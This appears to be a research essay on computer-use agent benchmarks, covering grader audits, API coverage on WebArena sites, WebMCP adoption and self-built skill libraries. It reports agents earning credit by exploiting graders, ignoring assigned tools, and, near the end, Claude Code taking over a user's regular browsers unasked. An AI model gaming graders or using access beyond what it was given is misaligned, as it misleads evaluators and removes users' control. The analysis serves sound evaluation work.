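*OSWorld 2.0* ran two audits for scoring errors before the benchmark's release. One looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as exploiting files, APIs, browser storage or a project's metadata. This audit involved inspecting the graders, having coding agents write tests that tried to fool them, and reading the records of agents' attempts. The other looked for correct work that scored too low, for example because of a harmless difference in formatting.

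A coding agent first wrote tests for each task's grader based on the expected solutions. Two people then independently completed the task and checked that the instruction and scoring made sense. Finally, several frontier models attempted it, which sometimes revealed unexpected solutions.

The last stage, which uses the models' attempts, matters most for agents that use code, because the first two could miss a valid script. The first is based on expected solutions, and the people in the second probably used the applications in the ordinary way. The last stage would reveal such a script only if some of the models wrote scripts, which they probably did, since terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions in the official results.

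When the audit found correct work scoring too low, the designers loosened the check or added a model as a judge with a list of yes-or-no questions, provided the range of acceptable results was narrow enough to define. Such judges account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of any single task's score. The designers tested each judge on correct results and on incorrect ones that looked similar.

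Otherwise, they made the instruction more specific or dropped the task. A more specific instruction makes grading easier, but it can rule out a route, as some of XLANG Lab's edits to OSWorld-Verified did. That is still fairer than failing an agent over a condition that exists only in the grader, because the agent can read the restriction before it starts.

### Grading one forum post

In one WebArena task, an agent has to post a question on a forum asking whether you need a car in New York. One agent might fill in the forum's form and click submit, while another sends the same text through an API. Both have done what the user asked, so a neutral grader has to inspect the resulting post.

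The grader should start with the post stored on the server. It can query the database or open the forum in its own fresh browser, then check the forum, the author and the wording. WebArena's original check does much of this and would pass both agents. Checking for the form's network request or the address in the agent's own browser would fail the agent that used the API.

The grader also has to look at the post as a reader would see it. The API might accept text that the form would reject, or leave out a setting that the form fills in automatically. If the line breaks appear as stray symbols, the agent that used the API has made a real mistake, and the grader should catch it.

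Next, the grader should compare the rest of the forum before and after the run. A script that retries after a slow response can publish the same question twice, and so can an agent that clicks the button twice. The original check opens only the latest post, so it would miss the duplicate in both cases. Any penalty should be the same for both.

The record of the agent's actions should affect the score only if the instruction limits the method. If the user had asked the agent to use the website's form, the grader would need the record to see that the second agent hadn't. It would also need to check whether the first agent had filled in the form or had opened the page and run a script in it.

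Designers can test such a grader before any model attempts the task. They would make a correct post and some near misses, such as a post in the wrong forum, a duplicate and an unsubmitted draft. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends testing graders on both correct and incorrect work. Designers would also make each example twice, once with the form and once with the API. The two versions should always get the same verdict, so any difference would reveal a bias toward one route.

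## Whether the gains carry over to websites without usable APIs

Every site in the WebArena tests had an API, and Song and colleagues wrote 13 of the forum's 31 endpoints themselves. The results may therefore be a poor guide to performance on sites whose owners offer no API.

### What WebArena's sites offer

The table gives Song and colleagues' own ratings of each API.

| Site | Endpoints | Rating | API-only success | Example of a gap |
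|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | 43.9% | Finding a username from a displayed name |
| Map | 53 | Good | 45.4% | None named |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 25.1% | Adding items to a wish list |
| Shop administration | The same 556 | Fair | 20.3% | Deleting reviews |
| Forum | 31, originally 18 | Poor | 18.9% | Searching posts |

Success correlates more closely with the rating than with the number of endpoints. The agent did as well with the map's 53 endpoints as with GitLab's 988, because most map tasks need only a place search or a route. But the tasks differ from site to site, so the effect of an API's quality can't be separated from the difficulty of its tasks using this table.

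The forum gives cleaner evidence because the researchers changed only the API there. The original 18 endpoints lacked functions such as voting on a post, and the API-only agent solved 10 of the 106 tasks with them (9.4%), one fewer than the browsing agent. With 31 endpoints, it solved 20 (18.9%). Song and colleagues wrote the added endpoints without looking at WebArena's tasks.

Half of a random sample of 100 WebArena tasks were judged impossible through APIs alone. Of the other 50, the API-only agent solved 33 (66%), misunderstood 6 and failed 11 because of errors in its API calls, such as badly formatted requests.

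### How the gain depends on coverage

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen on sites with poorer APIs. Let c be the share of tasks that an API can solve, and let g be the agent's success rate when it only browses. If the agent uses the API wherever it can and browses for everything else, then:

hybrid success ≈ c × 0.66 + (1 − c) × g

With g = 0.148 from the browsing agent's score and c = 0.5 from the sample, the formula predicts 40%, close to the hybrid agent's 38.9%. If only a fifth of the tasks had a usable API, the prediction would fall to 25%. If none did, it would be 14.8%, the same as browsing.

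Subtracting g from both sides gives the gain over browsing:

gain ≈ c × (0.66 − g)

The gain therefore shrinks in proportion to coverage, and it also shrinks as the browsing agent improves.

| Success by browsing alone (g) | Gain at c = 0.5 | Gain at c = 0.2 | Gain at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8% | 25.6 points | 10.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 40% | 13.0 points | 5.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 60% | 3.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
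| 66% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If g were above 66%, an agent that always preferred the API would do worse than one that only browsed. This was roughly the case on GitLab for Bechard and colleagues' strongest browsing agents, which did as well as the terminal agents or better.

The formula assumes that the agent recognises which tasks an API can solve, and that it gains nothing from combining API calls and browsing within a task. It also assumes that browsing works equally well on tasks with and without an API, and that the 66% figure would hold for other APIs.

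Some of these assumptions are wrong even for WebArena. On the forum, the formula predicts at most 29%, the sum of the API-only and browsing scores, but the hybrid scored 51.9%. If we estimate each site's c by dividing its API-only score by 0.66, the formula's predictions for GitLab, the map and the shop are four to six points too high. These errors partly cancel in the overall score. The sample is also small. With 50 tasks out of 100, the true c could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, which would put the prediction between 35% and 46%.

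The 66% is also out of date, since newer models make fewer errors with both APIs and browsers. Chow and colleagues' results suggest what the gain might be now. An API raised their agents' success rate by 24 points on shop administration, where it helped most. If a fifth of tasks were on sites like that and the rest were on sites with no API, the overall gain would be about five points.

### How many sites offer an API

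We would like to know c for the tasks people give agents on the open web. It is probably lower there than on WebArena, which Song and colleagues chose partly for its APIs. They say that alternatives such as Mind2Web and WebVoyager don't support API calls, and they mention Amazon as a real site with no API for shopping. Zhang and colleagues say that developers often restrict outside access to their APIs, particularly in mobile apps, to keep control of their platforms.

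In April 2026, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, scanned the 200,000 most visited domains for standards that help agents, leaving out categories such as advertising servers. Two of these standards are the API catalog, a file at a fixed address that lists a site's public APIs, and the MCP Server Card, which describes the tools on a site's Model Context Protocol server and how to log in. According to Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, fewer than 15 sites had either.

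Cloudflare (2026) announced on 17 April that it would update the figures weekly. *A Developer's Guide to WebMCP* (Nnorukam, 2026) gives the figures for 17–23 May, which cover 111,076 domains.

| Standard | What it gives an agent | Share of sites | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown on request | A plainer version of a page to read | 5.3% | 5,887 |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | A way to find and buy products | 4.4% | 4,888 |
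| API catalog | A list of the site's APIs | 0.15% | 167 |
| MCP Server Card | A description of the site's MCP tools | 0.11% | 122 |
| WebMCP | Functions offered by the page itself | 0% | 0 |

Catalogs and cards became at least ten times as common in just over a month, but about 99.8% of sites still had neither.

We can't use these percentages as c. They count files that advertise an API, but a site can have a large API without publishing a catalog, or publish a catalog for an API that does little of what its visitors want. Also, c is a share of tasks, and people's tasks are concentrated on a small number of sites, so a good API on one very popular site could matter more than catalogs on a thousand obscure ones. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page also cautions that some of the standards are irrelevant to some sites. A newspaper, for example, may have no functions to offer.

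The figures show that an agent can rarely look up an unfamiliar site's API in a standard place. It has to know the API already, search for documentation, or rely on someone who has found the documentation in advance, as Song and colleagues did.

### Keys, limits and blocks

Even when a website has an API, whether an agent can use it depends on who the user is. In WebArena, the API-only agent had an administrator's access token for the shop's management system, which let it change prices and delete products. A shop employee might have such a token, but a customer would not.

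An agent that works in the user's own browser can use a session that is already logged in, while a program that calls an API usually needs separate permission. Jesus and Morrison call the shared session "arguably unsafe" and prefer OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an agent limited access without sharing the whole session. In the May figures, 5.2% of sites specified where agents could request access this way.

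Site owners can also limit how many requests an API accepts. These limits would most affect tasks where code has the largest advantage, such as collecting thousands of orders and counting the cancelled ones. A script that needs 200 pages of results may reach the limit halfway through, though a browsing agent would be unlikely to get through 200 pages at all.

Blocking affects both routes. Nnorukam reports that 8.7% of requests from AI bots receive a "forbidden" reply. Much of this traffic comes from crawlers that gather pages in bulk, so we can't infer from this figure how often sites turn away an agent acting for one person. When a site does, a browsing agent may fail too, so blocking can lower g as well as c in the formula. The GUI therefore isn't necessarily the better route on a live site that blocks agents.

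A site's rules can favour functions over clicks. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, offers agents a set of functions and, in *Web MCP tools*, tells agent developers not to work around a function by operating the page's controls. A GUI-only benchmark on live Shopify stores would require agents to ignore that instruction. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which any site could state whether it prefers agents to use an API, MCP tools or the page itself. Agents would still use the page on sites that offered nothing else.

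### WebMCP on Shopify and elsewhere

The quickest way to raise c may be for a large platform to add functions to every site it hosts. Shopify did this in August 2026 with WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page register functions with the browser, so that an agent in that browser can call them instead of finding and clicking buttons. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) announced that the functions were live on every storefront built with Liquid, Shopify's template language, with nothing for shop owners to install. The 0% in the May figures is out of date, at least for shops.

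Shopify's original ten functions covered searching the catalogue, managing the cart and going to checkout. Its current documentation lists 17, including one that places an order after the buyer confirms it. The checkout functions work only on eligible pages, and elsewhere the agent has to hand over to the shopper. nekuda reports in *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* that some functions failed on certain pages in its own test, and blames this on Shopify giving every store the same set.

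Even after a site adopts a standard, it can leave out functions that several of WebArena's shop tasks need. This list has functions for finding a product and adding it to the cart, but none for wish lists or writing reviews. To change the delivery address of a past order, the agent can call a function that opens the order history page, but it has to do the rest by clicking, if the shop allows the change at all.

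Few agents can use WebMCP so far. Google (2026) describes it as a proposed standard and offers it through an origin trial, a temporary public test for which site owners register. The trial began with Chrome 149 and, according to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), runs through Chrome 156. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists an Edge trial that expires on 17 November 2026. Tiwari reports that Firefox and Safari have not committed to WebMCP. At its developer conference in May, Google (2026) named Expedia, Booking.com, Etsy, Instacart and Target among the companies experimenting with WebMCP, but an experiment may cover only one function on one page.

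Sites that offer functions to agents may also wait a long time before any agent calls them. Nnorukam added three WebMCP functions to his personal website in February 2026, and no outside agent called any of them in 93 days. This is weak evidence about demand, because it comes from one small site and no browser in general use fully supported the early version of the interface he used. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* includes a plan to measure how often agents call WebMCP functions, which would give much better evidence.

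Future counts of WebMCP sites will also need careful reading. Cloudflare now lets any site on its network switch on WebMCP without writing code. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that the preview has two sets of functions. One reads information about the origin of images, and the other passes on functions from an MCP server the site already runs. A site with no such server could switch on WebMCP and be counted as an adopter, yet an agent would still have to click to buy a ticket or file a form there.

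WebMCP also needs a browser, because its functions belong to a page and act on the user's open session. An agent with only a terminal would first have to launch a browser and load the page. Google warns that the standard is mainly for browsers with a person present. Hybrid agents are therefore the most likely to benefit, since they already have a browser and can click when a function is missing.

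### MCP servers and NLWeb

*TheMCPCompany* (2025) predicts that the coverage problem will disappear because models will soon act mainly through MCP tools, with a tool for every operation in every application. As evidence, it cites the many services that already run MCP servers and a registry that tracks them. But its benchmark, which simulates a company's internal services, can't test this prediction, because the researchers built servers that expose everything each service can do and so set coverage, c, close to 1 by design.

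The count of MCP Server Cards probably understates how many servers there are. Shopify was offering MCP access to its stores before the May scan, and its *Special Winter 26 Edition Update* (2025) extended that access to Shopify-hosted stores built with Hydrogen, its toolkit for custom storefronts. Yet the scan found only about 122 cards. An agent that relies on the cards to find servers will miss Shopify's, even though it could use them if it knew where Shopify puts them.

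Adoption of NLWeb, the question-answering interface from the experiment with four online shops, is harder to assess because Nnorukam's table has no entry for it. NLWeb would also cover only part of what people do on a site. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a layer for retrieving content, and they propose web verbs because they think the web needs a similar layer for actions. The NLWeb agents that Steiner and colleagues tested needed additional MCP functions to fill a cart and pay.

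Their results also show that agents use more tokens when functions differ between sites. Agents used about 140,000 tokens per task with MCP, where each shop had its own function names and result format, and about 71,000 with NLWeb, where all the shops shared one vocabulary. Even if every site had an API, an agent that visited many sites would probably spend much of its effort learning how each one worked.

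### What code can do on a site with no API

Some of the benefits of code don't depend on the site's owner providing an API. An agent can control the browser with a script, as Lu and colleagues' agent does, and save many steps while using the same pages a person would. Some agents also build their own functions from what they observe on a site.

Another approach is to search stored copies of a site's pages, as Steiner and colleagues' RAG agent did. It completed more tasks than the agents that used MCP or browsed the sites. It used 47,000 tokens per task, a fifth as many as the browsing agent. For searching, it needed only the shops' permission to crawl their pages.

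The approach has limits on the open web. Some sites block crawlers or load their content only when a visitor interacts with the page, and a stored copy may show an outdated price. Buying something still requires a function or a live page. The gains from working without a browser may therefore carry over to reading tasks on many sites without an API, but not to tasks that change something on the site.

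### How to test transfer directly

The clearest experiment would keep the tasks fixed and remove the API in stages. Researchers could run a browsing agent and a hybrid agent on WebArena several times with the same model. The hybrid agent would have all the API endpoints in the first run, a random half in the second, a fifth in the third, and none in the last.

If the formula is right, the hybrid's score will fall steadily towards the browsing agent's as endpoints are removed. If it ends up lower than the browsing agent's, the hybrid is doing worse because it looks for APIs that aren't there or because its prompt is full of instructions it can't use. If it stays higher with no endpoints at all, part of the apparent gain from the API came from something else. This could well happen on the forum, where the hybrid solved many tasks that neither of the other agents could.

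To simulate a website without a usable API, researchers would have to block the endpoints on the server, because telling agents not to use them may not work. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents received MCP tools for a software task that they could also do from the command line. Only 6 of 21 runs used the assigned tools exclusively. Changing the prompt did not fix this, but removing the command-line alternative did.

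A second experiment would give the agents ordinary user accounts on live sites. The researchers would collect tasks that people want done, without first checking whether an API exists, and compare the hybrid's gain on sites with a usable API to its gain on sites without one. Sites change and block visitors, so both agents would need to attempt each task at about the same time, and the researchers should report how many attempts were blocked.

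The main comparisons on websites don't show whether the gains carry over to sites without usable APIs. Song, Bechard, Chow, Steiner and their colleagues all tested agents on sites that already had an API or to which the researchers had added one. The forum experiment comes closest, because it varied the number of endpoints on one site. With 18 endpoints, however, Song and colleagues report a result only for the API-only agent. Running the hybrid agent on the same 106 tasks with 18 endpoints, and then with none, would be an easy first test of how much of its 51.9% score depended on the API.

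## Agents that build their own APIs and skill libraries

On a site with no usable API, an agent may be able to build its own substitute. It can explore the site's pages, turn the actions that worked into functions such as search_product, and call those functions for similar tasks later. Researchers call a collection of these functions a skill library. If agents could build good skill libraries for any site, the gains from APIs would no longer depend on what site owners publish.

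The first papers on this idea reported gains of 7 to 20 points on WebArena. A later comparison with newer models found much less.

### Routines stored as text

AWM, the browsing agent that came within a few points of Song and colleagues' hybrid agent on WebArena, stores its routines as text. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, describe a loop that runs while the agent works through its tasks:

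1. The agent attempts a task with ordinary browser actions.
2. A language model reads the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If so, a model extracts routines that could recur in other tasks, replacing details such as "dry cat food" with placeholders such as {product-name}.
4. The routines go into the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same site.

A routine states its goal and lists the steps, with the state of the page, the reasoning and the action for each. The agent reads the routine as advice and still does all the clicking. Routines can build on one another. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then extended the routine to look up its zip code.

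The only check is the judge's verdict on the original attempt. AWM never tests the routine itself.

With GPT-4, AWM solved 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. BrowserGym, the framework AWM runs in, had a published score of 23.5%, but its agent also saw each page's HTML. Wang, Mao and colleagues therefore ran a version that saw only the accessibility tree, as AWM did, and reported that it solved 15.0%. This figure looks too low, because that version's scores on the five individual sites average nearly 19%. AWM's gain over it is probably about 16 or 17 points.

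Many WebArena tasks share a template, so an agent that learns as it goes will often get a near copy of a task it has already done. To measure how much this helped AWM, the researchers tested it on only one task from each template. AWM solved 33.2% of these tasks and the baseline solved 20.5%, so most of the gain remained.

### Functions written and tested in advance

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, have the agent explore a site before it receives any tasks. Each new skill goes through four stages:

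1. **Propose.** A language model looks at the page and the existing library, then suggests a short new skill, such as identifying a pill on Drugs.com by its imprint and colour.
2. **Practise.** The agent tries it, and a model judges from the screenshots and actions whether it worked.
3. **Write.** A model turns the successful attempt into a Python function that controls the browser through Playwright. A program scans the code for common mistakes.
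4. **Test.** The system runs the function, with invented inputs if it needs any, and debugs it.

Later functions can call earlier ones. One that applies several search filters, for example, first calls another that closes a pop-up.

After 160 rounds of exploration on each site, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. On four live sites, where the researchers judged the results by hand, it rose from 40.2% to 56.2% (from 23 to 32 of the 57 tasks). The functions made no difference to the score on a car site, where they often brought the agent to the right page but it failed at the last steps.

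An agent may still use a function badly or fail to see when it applies. GPT-4o had a function for searching recipes by type of cuisine but didn't recognise that the function could find a hamburger recipe. In another task it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their functions with the APIs that Song and colleagues had collected by hand. The two sets performed about equally well on the forum and the shop, but the hand-collected APIs did better on GitLab and the map. The forum and the shop had weaker APIs, so the self-built library was most competitive where an agent would most need one.

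### Functions learned on the job

Agent Skill Induction, or ASI, learns during its tasks as AWM does, but writes functions. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, also test each function more strictly. After a model has judged an attempt successful, the system takes these steps:

1. It writes functions for parts of the attempt. Typing "satisfied" into a search box and clicking "Search" becomes search_reviews("satisfied").
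2. It rewrites the attempt so that it calls these functions.
3. It deletes any ordinary actions after the last function call. If the final answer stayed in the script, the test would pass even with broken functions.
4. It runs the shortened script from the start and lets the agent finish the task.

The functions called in this run go into the library if the judge accepts the result, the run used at least one new function, and every function call changed something on the site. On the shopping site, ASI's functions passed in 15.6% of cases, while AWM added a new routine in 31.4%.

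With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 32.7% of WebArena's tasks without skills, 36.3% with AWM and 40.4% with ASI. ASI also used slightly fewer steps per task than the plain agent, 5.0 instead of 5.6.

Another experiment on the shop suggests that testing a routine matters more than making it executable. The agent completed 32.6% of tasks with untested text routines, the same as with no routines (though the paper's main results give 34.8% for AWM there). It completed 39.0% with tested routines written as text and 40.1% with tested functions it could call, a difference of only two tasks out of 187.

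Callable functions have a clearer advantage on long, repetitive jobs. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues asked the agents to update a customer's billing and shipping addresses after a move. ASI needed four steps and AWM needed 27, while the agent without skills reached the 50-step limit before finishing.

### Wrapping what the site already offers

Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, argue that agents shouldn't have to invent skills, because the site's designers have already built searches, filters and comment forms. WALT looks for these features and wraps each one in a function, which the researchers call a tool:

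1. An agent explores the main sections of the site and proposes a list of tools with little overlap.
2. It demonstrates each feature, while the system records several ways of locating every button and field.
3. A second agent turns the record into a script. Most steps are fixed actions, but the script can call a model where the page is unpredictable.
4. The second agent replaces clicks with a web address where it can. One address may contain the search term, category and sort order that would otherwise take several menu choices.
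5. A fresh browser agent tries the tool on test inputs, and the second agent repairs any failures.

The system tries to minimise

FailRate + StepCount + AgenticRatio,

where FailRate is the share of test inputs on which the tool fails, StepCount is the number of operations in the script, and AgenticRatio is the share of steps that need a model. Only tools that pass within a fixed number of attempts reach the working agent. Most passed at once, and a few needed four attempts.

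WALT scored 50.1% on WebArena, with GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini operating the browser. That is well above ASI's 40.4%, but WALT used newer models, so the difference is weak evidence about the tools.

A better comparison comes from the classified-ads site in VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark whose tasks often depend on images. GPT-5-mini solved 57.5% of the 234 tasks there without tools and 61.5% with them, a gain of about nine tasks. The average number of steps fell from 8.9 to 6.5. When the researchers demonstrated the features themselves, the resulting tools raised the score to 66.0%, so better exploration could improve the results further.

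### Replaying clicks and calling endpoints

Zheng and colleagues call their functions APIs, but the functions work by operating the page. They resemble the web verbs that Jiang and colleagues propose, except that the agent writes its own functions.

A function can also send a request straight to one of the site's endpoints. The agent then leaves the GUI altogether.

| Method | What the agent reuses | How it reaches the site | What is likely to break it |
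|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Written advice | The agent clicks for itself | Large changes to how the site works |
| SkillWeaver and ASI | Browser scripts | The script clicks and types | A moved or renamed control |
| WALT | Browser scripts and addresses | The script clicks, or opens a page directly | A changed control or address format |
| Unbrowse | Endpoint calls | A request without a page | A changed endpoint, data format or login |

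The distinction also affects grading. A function that replays clicks should usually pass the network checks in WebArena Verified, but a direct endpoint call that makes the same change would usually fail them.

On a site without a published API, a skill library of browser scripts can do only what the pages allow, at roughly the speed they allow. To get the structured data and speed of an API, an agent has to find the endpoints that the pages use.

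### Finding undocumented endpoints

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* presents Unbrowse, a system that records the requests a site's pages send in the background while an agent browses. It filters out requests for advertising, analytics and images, then works out each remaining endpoint's address, inputs, reply format and login requirements. It packages the result as a function and publishes it in an index that other agents can search. Passwords and tokens stay on the user's machine.

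When an agent makes a request, Unbrowse first looks for a function stored locally, then searches the shared index. It opens a browser only if both searches fail. The index covered more than 500 domains and about 10,000 endpoints when the paper appeared.

The lead author works at Unbrowse AI, and the other two authors are at the National University of Singapore. The system charges agents to search the index and install functions, so the paper's speed claims also promote a commercial product.

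The main test covered 94 domains. Unbrowse took an average of 0.95 seconds per request, compared with 3.40 seconds for a browser controlled by Playwright, and it was faster on every domain. On the median domain it was 5.4 times as fast. But the conditions were close to ideal:

- All 94 domains were already in the index, and the researchers timed the third request, after two to warm up the cache.
- Every task was a lookup, such as the number of stars on a GitHub repository.
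- The browser followed a fixed script. It was not an agent with a model choosing each click.

The test therefore measures the time an agent saves by not loading a page, about 2.5 seconds. An agent that has to think before each click would presumably save more. The test doesn't show whether agents complete more tasks this way.

Unbrowse produced a publishable function for 18 of 20 domains that were new to it. It could identify no endpoints on the other two. The check before publication covers the package's structure, such as whether it has all the required fields, but doesn't call the endpoints to see whether they work, so this 90% isn't a task success rate either.

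Still, if most sites have endpoints like these, agents could use code for a much larger share of tasks than the number of published API catalogs suggests. The evidence so far is about reading data. Placing an order or submitting a form may require a login, a temporary token and several requests in the right sequence, and an agent can't safely practise by placing real orders. Whether an agent is allowed to use an undocumented endpoint is a separate question.

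Sharing functions adds a security problem because someone could publish a function that sends the user's query to the publisher's own server. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* acknowledges that an attacker could get a function past the structural check and make it malicious later.

### Do self-built functions help strong models?

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested three agent programs with and without their functions. WALT and SkillWeaver used the functions their developers had released, and Song and colleagues' hybrid agent used its hand-collected APIs. After roughly reproducing the published results for WALT and SkillWeaver, the researchers ran all three programs with five models.

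The table gives success rates on WebArena's single-site tasks, without and then with the functions.

| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hand-collected APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 31.2% |
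| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

The hand-collected APIs raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. The self-built functions changed scores by −2.4 to +4.9 points. A change of two points is about 15 tasks, which could easily be chance, so these functions probably made little difference for GPT-5. On VisualWebArena, SkillWeaver's functions lowered the scores of four of the five models.

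The last column makes the APIs look more useful than they are, however. Without functions, GPT-5 solved 36.5% of the tasks in the hybrid agent's program and 52.9% in WALT's. Adding the APIs raised the hybrid agent's score to 49.9%, still below what GPT-5 achieved in WALT's program by browsing alone. As on GitLab, the APIs made up for weak browsing, and the experiment doesn't show what they would add to WALT's agent.

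Lou and colleagues conclude that self-built functions mainly transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. GPT-5-mini appears to have written WALT's tools. The three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools all improved with them, but GPT-5 did not.

To check this, the researchers had different models write the functions for one site in each program. On the forum, GPT-5 solved 47.4% of tasks without WALT's tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o and 48.2% with tools written by GPT-5. GPT-5-nano solved 17.5% without the tools and between 24.6% and 29.8% with them, depending on which model had written them.

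This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In the SkillWeaver experiment, GPT-4o gained seven points from functions it had largely produced itself. Without the functions, Mistral Large scored about the same as GPT-4o, but it gained nothing from them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nearly eight points from its own ASI skills.

ASI and AWM also differ from the programs in this comparison because they learn from the tasks they are doing. Their routines come from tasks similar to later ones, so an agent can benefit from remembering a solution even without a stronger model's help. The results for WALT and SkillWeaver give reason to doubt that functions prepared in advance help a strong model, but they don't show whether such a model would gain from learning as it works.

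Part of the problem was that agents had little use for many of the functions. SkillWeaver had an average of 88 per site, and a large share went unused across all of WebArena. Many did long, specific jobs, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale. WALT had only eight tools per site, and agents did 45% of the tasks without calling any. With the hand-collected APIs, agents combined two or more functions on 52% of tasks. Lou and colleagues recommend writing short functions for predictable operations and leaving the decisions to the agent.

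In another experiment, a model rewrote SkillWeaver's functions as written instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with neither, probably because it could follow the useful parts and ignore the rest. GPT-5-nano did not show the same improvement. AWM's simpler format may therefore be better for strong models.

### Moving skills to other models and sites

The SkillWeaver experiment supports the idea that weak models can benefit from a stronger model's work. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena when it used functions that GPT-4o had developed.

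Prabhu and colleagues report the opposite, that stronger models benefit more. On the classified-ads tasks, WALT's tools added 1.5 points for GPT-4.1, 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0 for GPT-5-mini. These gains are about four, six and nine tasks, so the trend is weak evidence against the larger comparison.

Skills are harder to move between sites, because most refer to particular buttons and pages. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues took skills learned on three WebArena sites and tested them on live sites of the same kind, with ten requests for information per site.

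| Live site | No skills | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

The product search worked on Target, but the sorting function did not, because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. The agents usually noticed such mismatches and avoided the function. When the researchers let ASI revise its library on the new sites, its success rates stayed the same and it took slightly fewer steps.

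Ten requests per site is a small test, and all of them were for information. Functions that call endpoints would probably transfer worse than these, since one shop's addresses and field names won't work on another shop's server.

### When a site changes

A redesign can make a skill fail, as Target's sidebar did with the sorting function. A function that calls an endpoint would still work after a change in page layout, but it could fail if the site's developers changed the endpoint's address, fields or login. They have no reason to announce such changes if they never meant outsiders to use the endpoint.

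WebArena's sites stay the same from one test to the next, so its scores can't measure how quickly skills decay. The systems do have some protection against site changes. WALT's scripts have several ways to find each control, and if a script still fails, a fresh agent takes over. But Prabhu and colleagues expect problems from major redesigns and from experiments that show different layouts to different visitors.

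Unbrowse tests its functions every six hours and compares the format of each reply with the format on record. It tests only requests that read data, since testing an order function would place an order. When it ranks functions, it also gives less weight to those that nobody has updated recently:

freshness = 1 / (1 + d/30),

where d is the number of days since the last update. After 30 days a function's freshness has fallen by half. When the paper appeared, the system could count repeated failures but did not yet withdraw a function automatically because of them.

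An API call that fails outright is easier to handle than one that returns data whose meaning has changed, because the agent can go back to browsing. For example, if a site stops including tax in a price field, the response will have the same format and the agent may report the wrong price.

Researchers could directly measure how skill libraries decay using GitLab, which is open-source and has many past versions. They could build one library of browser scripts and one of endpoint calls on an old version, then run both on a series of newer versions and count the functions that still work on each to see which kind lasts longer.

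### What exploration costs

On the four live sites, SkillWeaver used 640 rounds of exploration to gain nine more successes on 57 tasks. The functions remain available afterwards, so the amount of exploration per success falls with use, but someone who visits a site once would not benefit from the exploration.

Unbrowse's first visit is much cheaper. It took an average of 12.4 seconds to find and publish the endpoints on a new domain, compared with 3.4 seconds for an ordinary scripted visit and 0.95 seconds for a stored function. The number of later uses needed to recover the extra time is therefore

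(12.4 − 3.4) / (3.4 − 0.95) ≈ 3.7,

or about four, within the paper's own estimate of three to five.

Exploring a live site can also do harm. Zheng and colleagues instructed their agents not to create accounts or contact people, and during the live tests checked every action before the agent took it. Such precautions make it hard to learn functions for buying, posting and submitting forms, which are among the tasks where a reliable function would be most useful.

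Lou and colleagues found that using a library's functions generally raised token use in all three programs, because the agent has to read about the functions and choose among them. Only WALT, which has a short list of tools, reduced the number of steps.

ASI and AWM need no exploration in advance, but they start with nothing to reuse. On WebArena's map site, AWM did most of its learning in about the first 40 tasks. ASI also has to rerun tasks to test its new functions.

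The usual figures for steps and cost per task leave out this preparation. An agent that has practiced on a site for 160 rounds is in a different position from one seeing it for the first time, even if both are only allowed to click and type. A leaderboard that separates agents by interface should therefore also record whether an agent started with a skill library and what that library cost to build.

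## When a route around the GUI counts as gaming the benchmark

An agent that calls an undocumented endpoint may have found a quicker legitimate way to complete the task, or it may have skipped the work the benchmark is meant to test. Checking only the final state can't distinguish the two cases. An agent games a benchmark when it satisfies the scoring rule but defeats its purpose. To decide whether that happened, an evaluator needs to know what the designers and the user had said about the route.

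### Offered, unmentioned or forbidden

Sometimes an agent's designers give it a route around the GUI. Song and colleagues, for example, gave their hybrid agent an API, so the agent broke no rule by using it. If a reader mistakes its score for a measure of browsing skill, whoever published the score without listing the agent's tools is at fault.

Sometimes an agent takes a route that nobody has mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4 used the terminal to install Python packages during an OSWorld task, and nobody had told it not to. This happens outside benchmarks too. The programmer Simon Willison left Claude Code investigating a problem with a dialog and came back to find it opening pages in his regular Firefox and then in Safari. He hadn't mentioned browser automation and hadn't thought the agent could control those windows. He was fascinated, but another user might object to an agent taking over the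 browser they use for email and banking.

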